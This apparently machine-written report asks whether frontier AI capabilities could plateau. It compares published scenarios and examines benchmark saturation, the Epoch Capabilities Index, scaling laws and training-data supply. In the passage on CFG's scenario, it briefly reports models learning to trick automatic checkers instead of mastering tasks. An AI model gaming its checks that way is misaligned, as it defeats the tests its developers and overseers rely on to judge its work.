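# The plateau scenario for AI: what it would take for progress to stall on every front

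## What a plateau in AI would mean and who has described one

A plateau in artificial intelligence (AI) is a period of years in which the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which researchers call frontier models, improve only marginally. Since the late 2010s, each generation of these models has clearly outdone the one before. In a plateau, the best system on sale three or five years from now would closely resemble today's best, though it might well be cheaper, faster and much more widely used.

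Several public bodies and research institutes take seriously the possibility of a plateau, in which frontier AI capabilities stay near their present level for years. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), concluded that a halt at roughly the capabilities of 2025 is plausible through 2030 and that the evidence is too thin to discount it. The German appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* also includes a plateau scenario. It gives the scenario a probability of only 5%, on the grounds that progress would have to stagnate in four areas during the same few years: model training, agents, the use of AI in AI research, and robotics. This report examines whether a plateau could happen and whether it would require all four areas to stall together.

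### How developers make and improve a frontier model

A language model is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During pretraining, the first stage of training, developers have the model repeatedly predict the next word in vast quantities of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model would predict the same text better next time. Whatever grammar or chemistry the model learns ends up in the parameters because it helped with prediction, not because anyone programmed it in.

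All this takes computing power, or compute. Hobbs and colleagues report that since 2010 the compute used to train frontier models has more than quadrupled each year, while their parameters have grown 2.4-fold a year and their training data 2.6-fold. The case for this spending is based on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error or score to its size, data or compute. Over a wide range, more of each has predictably improved results. But the formulas describe past training runs, and they don't guarantee that the next reduction in error will bring an improvement users would notice, so a scaling law could in principle keep holding during a plateau.

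Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, follows pretraining. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code that has to pass a set of tests, and the training makes the attempts that scored well more likely. Since OpenAI released its o1 models in 2024, developers have increasingly used this method to train models to work through a problem step by step before they answer. Working in steps takes extra computation when the model is used, called inference compute to distinguish it from training compute. This gave developers a second way to spend money on better answers. Hobbs and colleagues note that gains from this kind of training appear to carry over to other subjects less readily than gains from pretraining do. They expect the fastest progress where answers are easiest to check, as in mathematics.

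Better methods also raise algorithmic efficiency, meaning that developers need less compute to reach a fixed level of performance. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times, per year. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Since physical training compute grew fourfold a year, effective compute grew by a factor of roughly 11 a year (the two estimates cover slightly different periods, so the result is inexact).

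A halt in the growth of training runs might not be enough to cause a plateau. If the largest training run stopped growing but methods kept improving at the old rate, effective compute would still nearly triple each year. Methods might not keep improving that fast, though, because researchers find better ones partly by running large experiments. Hobbs and colleagues treat it as an open question how far progress in algorithms depends on growth in compute. If it depends heavily, a shortage of chips would slow both.

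### The four drivers and how they depend on one another

A model on its own returns an answer and stops. An agent is a system in which software gives a model tools, some form of memory and a goal, and lets it take many steps. An agent asked to fix a bug in a program might open the files, edit one, run the tests, read the error message and try again. The amount of human supervision varies.

The four drivers in the appliedAI Institute's scheme are agents, model training and architecture (a model's internal design, which for nearly all current frontier models is a transformer), automated AI research, and robotics. To be included, an area had to be highly uncertain over the next three years, affect the speed of progress, and leave signs that an observer could track. The institute deliberately left out chips and electricity. A data centre takes two to four years from decision to operation, so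 the institute reasons that past decisions already fix most of the supply for those three years, and it treats that supply as a background condition that affects every scenario alike. Not everyone would accept this, since other scenario writers list a shortage of compute among the main causes of a plateau.

In the plateau scenario, training stalls because larger models bring diminishing returns, the later stages of training saturate, and no new design overcomes these limits. Agents remain useful only for narrow, well-defined tasks and still need people to watch them. AI helps researchers with code and routine analysis but doesn't make the research itself much faster, so human researchers remain the bottleneck. Robots stay in controlled environments because nobody solves the problems of battery life, dexterity and autonomy in time.

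These descriptions leave open how good an agent or an automated researcher has to be before it counts as one. The background material to *The future of AI* (2025), a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, gives thresholds for both. CFG defines an economically useful agent as one that can reliably plan and carry out clearly specified tasks of more than five steps, of a kind common in low-to-average-paid jobs. By its definition, automated AI research begins when agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold, whether or not anyone deploys them for it. The second threshold is high enough that a company could have AI write nearly all its code and still fall short, if most of its research and development time goes on other work.

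The drivers reinforce one another. A model that reasons better makes a more reliable agent and a more useful research assistant. Faster research produces better models, and faster software development produces better agents. Agents' planning and tool-use skills carry over to controlling robots. The appliedAI Institute adds that robotics speeds up research in turn, through quicker hardware development and manufacturing. That link is probably the weakest of these over three years.

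The institute writes that in a plateau "constraints in one area limit progress across all". This is hard to square with its argument that a plateau is improbable because it needs stagnation on every front. Agents, automated research and much of robotics draw on the same underlying models, so a stall in training could stall the rest. A joint stall would take a rare coincidence only if the four drivers were independent. The connection is loose, however. Developers can get more out of an unchanged model with better tools and more specialised training. Robot parts are also becoming cheaper, which, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, allows more experiments and more data, and that would continue whatever happened to language models. Model training depends very little on the other drivers, and would be almost unaffected even if robots failed completely. Much of the case for or against a plateau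 therefore depends on how far a stall in model training would spread.

### Plateau, slowdown and slow adoption

People who say that AI has hit a wall may mean one of three things. The first is a plateau as defined above. The second is a slowdown, in which systems keep improving but at a clearly lower rate than before. The third is slow adoption, in which systems improve quickly but businesses and public offices are slow to use them.

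A hypothetical example shows how a plateau differs from a slowdown. Suppose the length of the longest job an AI system can finish on its own doubles every four months. After three years, that length would have grown by a factor of 512. If each doubling took a year instead, it would have grown by a factor of 8, which is a drastic slowdown but still a clear change in what the system can do. In a plateau, the length would stay about the same. AI can therefore progress a great deal even at a third of its earlier rate, so evidence of such a slowdown is only weak evidence of a plateau.

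Adoption is distinct from capability, and the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) scores them on separate five-point scales. Two of its five scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", share the lowest capability score. In "Slow Burn", adoption is also at the bottom of the scale and the economic effect is limited. In "Open Frontier", cheap and freely available models spread through the economy, adoption reaches about 3, and considerably more people lose their jobs. The appliedAI Institute warns that a plateau in capability would not bring a plateau in impact, because organisations have yet to absorb what current systems can do.

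A disappointing productivity figure, or a survey in which few firms report higher profits, is therefore weak evidence by itself about the frontier. Such results may still affect the frontier later, because developers pay for larger training runs with investors' money, and investors expect customers. Hobbs and colleagues list a lag in productivity among the things that could weaken future investment, so slow adoption could help cause a plateau that did not exist when the results were reported.

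### Four scenarios under similar names

Hobbs and colleagues describe the flattest plateau. In their "Progress Stalls" scenario, AI scores the same in 2030 as in late 2024 on all nine OECD indicators. The indicators are language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition (the monitoring of one's own reasoning) and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; physical manipulation; and robotic intelligence. Each runs from 1 to 5, with 5 for human-level performance, and the leading systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every one.

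A five-step scale is coarse, though, so a fair amount of real improvement could leave a score unchanged. In the neighbouring scenario, "Progress Slows", AI systems are markedly better by 2030, but only four of the nine indicators rise by a full point, and both indicators for physical work remain at 2. The plateau scenario also isn't a complete stall, since the length of task that systems can finish doubles from its 2025 level before it stops growing.

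They also offer two variants that loosen the definition further. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", reinforcement learning continues to work for subjects such as coding and mathematics, and problem solving rises from 2 to 3, but the skill does not generalise. In "Simple AI Agents", metacognition rises instead. Agents can check their own strategy and progress well enough to do simple computer work with acceptable reliability, as well as harder work in fields with plentiful training data, such as software. If a plateau requires all four drivers to stall, this second variant does not qualify, because agents keep improving.

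In the appliedAI Institute's "Plateau" scenario, AI capabilities improve "only marginally" on today's frontier models between 2026 and 2029. AI can still become cheaper, faster and more reliable, with better interfaces and modest specialisation by field. However, it cannot work unsupervised for long periods or consistently reason correctly under ambiguity. In the institute's comparison of its projections, agents offer "narrow, tool-like assistance", AI assists with coding and routine analysis, and the gap between laboratory robots and production robots persists.

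Some of the details in the appliedAI Institute's plateau scenario do not fit its definition. The web edition, last updated in August 2026, lists scores that stagnate below 50% on ARC-AGI-2, a test built on unfamiliar abstract puzzles, as one sign of a plateau, but the same page records a best score of 84.6%. The scenario also depends on a persistent gap between simulation and real use in robotics, which the institute's full study elsewhere calls solved for production work. A plateau has to start from the present level, and anything below that would be a decline. The phrase "only marginally" is the safer guide to what the institute means.

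In CFG's "Plateau", AI settles into useful but narrow applications, and the automated research that powers CFG's faster scenarios never gets going. By mid-2026 coding agents are as routine in software teams as version control, and training against automatic checkers yields remarkable gains on tightly defined tasks. But every field needs its own checker, and the models often learn to trick the checker instead of mastering the task. By late 2026 general progress has flattened. In 2027 a fictional market leader, FrontierAI, stakes its future on a training run with five times the compute of any public model. The scenario has two endings. In "A bright winter", the new agent is only modestly better, AI shares collapse, and by 2029 people regard AI as an ordinary tool. In "Decentralised mayhem", the training run succeeds, a rival releases an open model of similar ability, and criminals make use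 of it. Only the first ending is a plateau that lasts for years, because in the second the pause ends in 2027.

"Slow Burn", a scenario from the Government Office for Science, describes a slowdown rather than a plateau. Progress slows after 2028, but by 2030 AI writes nearly all code, outperforms experts in fields where answers are easy to verify, and matches a competent human assistant on well-scoped tasks, though a person still needs to step in occasionally. The office states that even its lowest capability score means systems "substantially more capable than those available today". None of its five scenarios includes a plateau, so a slowdown is the least progress it plans for.

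### What the scenario writers blame

The causes differ nearly as much as the outcomes. CFG makes four assumptions. First, developers use up the high-quality text on the internet, substitutes prove costly and ineffective, and additional compute brings sharply diminishing returns. Second, agents lose track of long tasks. Third, adoption takes years because every deployment needs customisation, security reviews and staff training. Fourth, private funding for huge training facilities dries up amid trade conflict and economic uncertainty. CFG needs these problems to reinforce each other, with the data problem discouraging investors just when a more expensive experiment is the only remaining hope of progress.

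Hobbs and colleagues are less committal and list several possible causes. Larger models or more reasoning training could stop adding capability, compute and data could run short, or investment could fall steeply. Public caution could also cause a plateau, as could policy that halts development by design or by accident. The technical version also requires that no innovation on the scale of the transformer arrives in time. They compare a plateau in AI to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag climbs steeply near the speed of sound. The comparison helps show what a plateau would feel like, since air travel kept spreading for decades at the same speed. It is weaker as an argument, because engineers knew the physical reason a faster airliner was impractical, whereas nobody has established that any of the limits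 listed for AI will stop progress.

They also give two reasons to doubt that progress will stop completely, though neither is evidence against a slowdown. Past trends suggest that at least some useful new algorithms will appear by 2030, and larger models or more reasoning training would probably still bring some improvement, even if it was disappointing.

The appliedAI Institute describes its plateau in terms of diminishing returns and unforeseen bottlenecks, but when it discusses probabilities, it treats an outside shock, such as a major accident, a geopolitical disruption or a shortage of resources, as the only plausible cause. The Government Office for Science attributes the low capability score in its "Slow Burn" scenario to scarce compute, the limits of current architectures and a lack of good data for specialised work. In "Open Frontier", the score is equally low because a conflict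 disrupts supply chains.

| | Hobbs and colleagues, "Progress Stalls" | appliedAI Institute, "Plateau" | CFG, "Plateau" | Government Office for Science, "Slow Burn" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Soon after 2025 to 2030 | 2026 to 2029 | Mid-2025 to 2029 | To 2030, slower after 2028 |
| Date of the evidence | To October 2025 | Last update August 2026 | To April 2025 | Publication in June 2026 |
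| Frontier at the end | About the level of 2025 | Marginally better than at the start | Useful but narrow; in one ending, a breakthrough in 2027 | Substantially better than in 2026 |
| Agents | Short, clear tasks with much human support | Narrow, tool-like help | Good specialists, weak generalists | Equal to a competent assistant on well-scoped tasks |
| AI in AI research | Little gain in developers' productivity | Help with code and routine analysis | No threefold speed-up | Faster research, short of full automation |
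| Robots | Simple tasks in heavily controlled settings | Gap between laboratory and production persists | No part in the story | Repetitive precision work in controlled settings |
| Main causes | Technical limits, lost investment, public caution or policy | Diminishing returns; outside shocks | Data wall, weak agents, slow adoption, lack of funds | Scarce compute, current architectures, lack of specialised data |
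| Adoption | Continues | Main source of change | Slow and steady | Wide, with tight limits on autonomy |
| Type of future | Plateau | Plateau | Plateau or short pause | Slowdown |

The plateau scenarios have different starting points. Hobbs and colleagues hold capabilities at the level of 2025, so any substantial advance since then counts against their scenario. The appliedAI Institute starts from the frontier models of 2026, so the same advance would only raise the level at which its plateau begins. A forecaster could therefore believe that the Hobbs scenario has failed and the appliedAI one is still possible. CFG fixed its content in April 2025, so readers can already compare its account of 2026 with events.

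The appliedAI Institute's three projections are a plateau, progress at roughly the recent pace, and acceleration. The institute calls them mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, but none covers a future in which AI improves at a third of its recent rate. That future is close to what the Government Office for Science describes, and the OECD paper has a separate scenario for it. Someone who expects such a slowdown has to count it as either a plateau or continued pace, and what the institute's 5% means depends on which they choose.

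## How to tell a plateau from slower progress

To tell a plateau from slower progress, we need a measure of capability that stays comparable over several years. Most AI tests don't provide one. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks, and once models can do nearly all of them, scores stop rising however much better the next models are.

### Why test scores level off

Scores on a benchmark usually follow an S-curve. While nearly every task is out of reach, a better model still scores close to 0%. Scores then climb steeply and flatten again near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the curve with one formula:

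score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b sets how sharply the score rises with capability, and it is steep when the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit better scores 73%, and models two, three and four units better score 88%, 95% and 98%. Capability rises by the same amount each time, but the gains in score shrink from 23 percentage points to 15, 7 and 3, so a plot of the scores alone would look like a plateau.

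Faulty tasks can make benchmark scores level off well below 100%. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair problems. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI audited had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 138 made up 27.6% of the set, so at least 16% of the set was faulty, and a flawless programmer might have scored no higher than about 84%. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. This contamination inflates scores, so it can hide a plateau.

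### How long the hardest tests lasted

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Some recent ones lasted about a year or less, even though their designers meant them to be very hard.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated after 14 months, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch published a corrected edition in June 2026. It addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Even if every error had kept the 2025 models from getting a correct answer, errors could explain less than half of the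 rise, provided they were about as common in Tier 4 as elsewhere.

A model's test score can change with its harness, the software that passes tasks to the model and manages what it keeps in view. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that on 3 September the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses features designed by OpenAI. The Innermost Loop (2026), a newsletter, describes a similar effect on what appears to be the same test, where an agent system built by Nvidia raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. A chart that mixes harnesses can therefore show a leap when the model hasn't changed. Using the same harness throughout avoids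 this, but if that harness is poor, the chart can miss abilities the model already has.

ARC-AGI-2, the older puzzle test, also has little room left above the 84.6% that the appliedAI Institute records.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links the tests

Ho and colleagues work around saturation by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Suppose an old model scored 50% on an easy test and a newer model scored 88%. If the slope is 1, the newer model is two units better. On a hard test, the newer model scored 27% and the latest model scored 73%, which is another two units. The latest model is therefore four units better than the old one, although the two never took the same test.

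In practice the researchers have to estimate the slopes as well, so they need many overlapping results. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. An algorithm then adjusted these numbers to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

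This still leaves the scale undetermined. The predicted scores stay the same if every capability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if the scale is stretched and the slopes are flattened to match. The researchers therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the roughly straight line in a plot of the results against time isn't built into the method.

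The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to a growing collection of results from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and the index has no maximum.

The ECI is a single number, so it misses some of a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, and that old values shift slightly whenever new results are added. The index also needs tests that the best models haven't mastered. If they scored near 100% on every benchmark, the formula could barely distinguish a very good model from a better one, and the ECI might flatten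 while capability kept growing.

### The frontier since 2023

Epoch AI lists each model that set a record on the index when it came out. A selection from the 1 September 2026 data shows that the rise has been uneven.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
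| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Epoch's later page on GPT-6 Astra lists its score as 167. The trend line Epoch had fitted to earlier models reached 165.3 on Astra's release date, so Astra was slightly above trend and well within the expected range.

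For almost a year after GPT-4, the record score on the index rose by only 0.3 points. GPT-4 led the index for longer than any other model has, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The fastest stretch in the table began within months of early 2024, when an observer could reasonably have suspected a plateau. A flat year is therefore weak evidence that several more will follow.

In the first of two analyses of the change of pace, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. The lines fit best with a bend at 8 April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. In 2,000 resampled versions of the data, two lines beat one 90% of the time on one standard criterion and about 80% of the time on another. The 90% interval for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could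 be anywhere between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold. Epoch did not test whether a smooth exponential curve would fit better than a bend.

The second analysis, with data to September 2026, separates models that reason step by step, such as o1, from other models. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The current rate is about 14 to 15 points a year, depending on the method.

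The acceleration may not extend to everything AI does. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures and found a speed-up in three: the ECI, a mathematics index, and the time horizons published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. All three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Its scores rose in a straight line, but it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

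### Readings from October and November 2026

On 5 November, METR published a study of Anthropic that used the company's own version of the ECI, which covers models it hasn't released. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

METR's wider estimate, for well-defined tasks, is double the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent increase look larger. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly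 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

Epoch's public index doesn't show this second acceleration. One reason may be that it leaves out unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that, from public models alone, one can argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The two indices also contain different tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's has more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives more of Epoch's at the top end. The indices differ on whether progress has sped up again, but neither points to a stall, and even the bottom of METR's range is faster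 than before.

The newest public models are less informative. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, but a tie doesn't show how fast either company is progressing. Epoch's trend line reaches about 168 in mid-November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174.

Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has proposed tracking the perplexity of its base models, which have had only pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It doesn't saturate the way a pass rate does, but like a scaling law, it tracks prediction rather than usefulness.

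### An illustrative test for a plateau

At 14 to 15 points a year, the ECI frontier would gain 42 to 45 points in three years, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. For illustration, a gain of under 5 points over those three years could count as a plateau, and a gain of about 20 as a slowdown.

GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, scores five points higher than GPT-5, released that August. In a plateau, developers would gain less than that in three years. GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an improvement most users would notice. Gaining another 20 points over three years would mean just under 7 points a year, which is close to the rate for non-reasoning models. A slowdown of this size would therefore roughly return progress to its 2023 and 2024 pace.

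The lower threshold also fits the OECD paper's "Progress Stalls" scenario, in which task length doubles once more. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. By the same conversion, a 20-point gain would be four doublings, or a 16-fold increase.

The thresholds leave a grey area in which a gain of 10 points, for example, would be hard to classify. Small gains would also be hard to distinguish from none, because the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is more than 6 points wide, which makes any gain of under 5 points uncertain. A departure from the existing trend would also take time to detect. If no model beat GPT-6 Astra's 167 before 1 January 2027, the frontier would still be within Epoch's expected range for that date, which starts at 166.2. Telling a plateau from a slowdown would take even longer, because the two differ by only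 about 5 points a year.

### Thousands of workplace tasks

Benchmark designers tend to pick tasks that a program can score, but much paid work can't be scored that way. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, instead had experienced workers evaluate language models' answers to thousands of tasks chosen to represent the labour market. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate of frontier models rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

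The title contrasts two patterns of automation. In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from failing at a group of tasks to succeeding at them, and the people who do them get little warning. In a rising tide, AI improves gradually on many tasks at once. The results looked more like a rising tide, because success rates were only slightly lower for longer tasks and improved over time for short and long tasks alike.

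A gain of 10 percentage points in success rates over five quarters is compatible with the rapid growth in METR's time horizons. Suppose success drops by 5 points each time a task doubles in length. A 10-point improvement at every task length would then quadruple the length of task at which models succeed half the time. When success falls this gradually with task length, someone who looks only at success rates could mistake steady progress for a slowdown.

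The researchers estimate that by 2030 models will reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most tasks in their data, depending on the tasks' length. The formula for the S-curve gives a similar result. Moving from 60% to 70% is a step of 0.44 on the logistic scale, and four more steps of that size, which would take until late 2030, lead to about 93%. But both calculations assume that past progress continues, so they can't be evidence against a plateau. The measured part of the trend ends before the models of 2026. The study also counts an answer as a success if its quality is "minimally sufficient", which in many jobs isn't good enough to send to a client without a check.

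### Whether higher scores mean more useful systems

Sceptics object that a rising index may show only that models are getting better at tests. For example, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out that by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

Recent results give the objection some support. *DAYJOB*, a benchmark from the commercial vendor Surge AI, gives agents 50 professional tax assignments in which they must search client records and spot issues the client has overlooked. A pass requires meeting at least 95% of the marking criteria, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts. Epoch's EBR-bench uses a complex board game to test whether AI learns from experience, and the first results suggested that it struggles to. Despite its ECI score,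 GPT-6.2 Astra seemed to Mowshowitz more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, though this is one user's opinion.

Most of this concerns the level of ability, whereas a plateau is about the rate of change. If benchmarks overstated useful ability by the same amount every year, the trend would be unaffected. The overstatement would have to grow steadily to produce a false trend, which could happen if developers put more effort into tuning models for tests each year. This version of the objection deserves the most attention. Epoch runs some of the evaluations itself and collects others from independent leaderboards, which limits selective reporting by developers but doesn't correct for models trained to do well on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

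The MIT FutureTech study is a better reply, because its rising success rates are based on workers' judgements. Scores on WeirdML V2 also kept rising, in conditions that developers hadn't made a focus of training. Neither result shows that useful ability is growing as fast as the ECI, but both are hard to reconcile with the idea that only test-taking has improved. The low score on the tax benchmark doesn't settle the matter, because a single set of results can't show a trend. The benchmark could be a useful check in later years, since its strict pass mark leaves the best models almost 90 percentage points to gain.

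Progress could still plateau only in work that is hard to check, as in CFG's scenario. An index weighted towards mathematics and code could then keep rising for some time, so a rising ECI is stronger evidence against a plateau in those two fields than against one in most office work.

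## Larger models and the supply of training data

Frontier models kept improving through 2026, but a capability index can't show which part of their training produced the gains. For much of the past decade, developers relied mainly on larger pretraining runs, with more parameters and more text. That approach could stop working if the gains from extra size became too small to matter, or if developers ran out of text.

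### The pretraining scaling law

Researchers judge pretraining by its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words and average about 0.8 of an English word. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so perfect prediction would mean a loss of 0.

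In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how large the model and dataset are, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^a is the extra loss from a model of limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

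The original constants were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart by reading the colour of each dot, and then repeated the fit. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made their fitting algorithm stop too early. They also reported margins of error so narrow that they would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them. Their constants implied that the best use of compute was about 70 tokens per parameter, although they had trained their own model, Chinchilla, on 20. The corrected formula agrees with the figure of 20:

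L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

One example is a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, as much text as Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Model term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 1× | 0.032 | 0.032 | 1.881 |
| 10 trillion | 15 trillion | 10× | 0.015 | 0.032 | 1.863 |
| Unlimited | 15 trillion | Unlimited | 0 | 0.032 | 1.849 |
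| 10 trillion | 150 trillion | 100× | 0.015 | 0.014 | 1.845 |

Making the model ten times larger lowers the loss by 0.018. Even an infinitely large model couldn't get below 1.849 on this dataset, because the data term stays at 0.032. If the dataset also grows tenfold, the loss falls to 1.845, which no model could reach on the original data. As long as data can keep growing with the model, the only lower limit is the irreducible loss, E.

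These figures are long extrapolations, since the largest models used to fit the formula had about 16 billion parameters and trained on at most 500 billion tokens. The formula's general form seems robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the constants barely change under three different ways of counting parameters. But the data term depends heavily on the fit. At 15 trillion tokens, it is 0.072 with the original constants and 0.013 with those in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), which refits the formula to 217 of the training runs. Estimates of how much a shortage of text would raise the loss therefore differ by a factor of more than five.

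### Smaller gains, but no sudden stop

In a power law such as A/N^a, every tenfold increase in N multiplies the term by the same fraction, here about 0.45. Going from 100 billion parameters to 1 trillion lowers the loss by 0.040, the next step lowers it by 0.018, and the one after that by 0.008. Each step adds ten times as many parameters as the last and lowers the loss by less than half as much, but the gain doesn't suddenly drop to zero at any size.

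To halve both the model term and the data term, a developer needs about 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so it has to rise 49-fold. At the historical growth rate of fourfold a year, that takes about 2.8 years. Three years of growth at that rate would therefore remove slightly more than half of the loss that training can remove. If compute stopped growing because chips or money ran short, this source of improvement would stop too, even if the scaling law still held.

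A lower loss does not necessarily mean a more useful model. The loss is an average over all tokens, many of which are easy to predict. An improvement of 0.018 could come from a sixfold rise in the probability of the right token for 1% of tokens, such as the answers to calculations. It could also come from slightly better guesses about punctuation.

Attempts to predict task scores from loss have had mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists some tasks on which ability appears abruptly and others on which larger models do worse. It also notes that loss tracks capability as long as the pretraining data stays the same. *LLMs on the Line*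 (2025) found that changing the pretraining data alters this relationship more than changing anything else. A shortage of human text would force developers to change their data, and they might then keep lowering the loss without getting the new skills that used to come with it.

### How much human text is left

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) made the best-known estimate of the supply, forecasting that high-quality text would run out in 2026. By 2024 they expected it to run out later, partly because developers had learned to make better use of the available text (Fortune, 2024).

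Villalobos and colleagues base their revised estimate on the roughly 250 billion web pages in Google's index. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, those pages hold about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judge that developers can use only 10% to 40% of this text without making their models noticeably worse, but that training on the usable text several times makes up for much of what is left out. After both adjustments, they put the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens.

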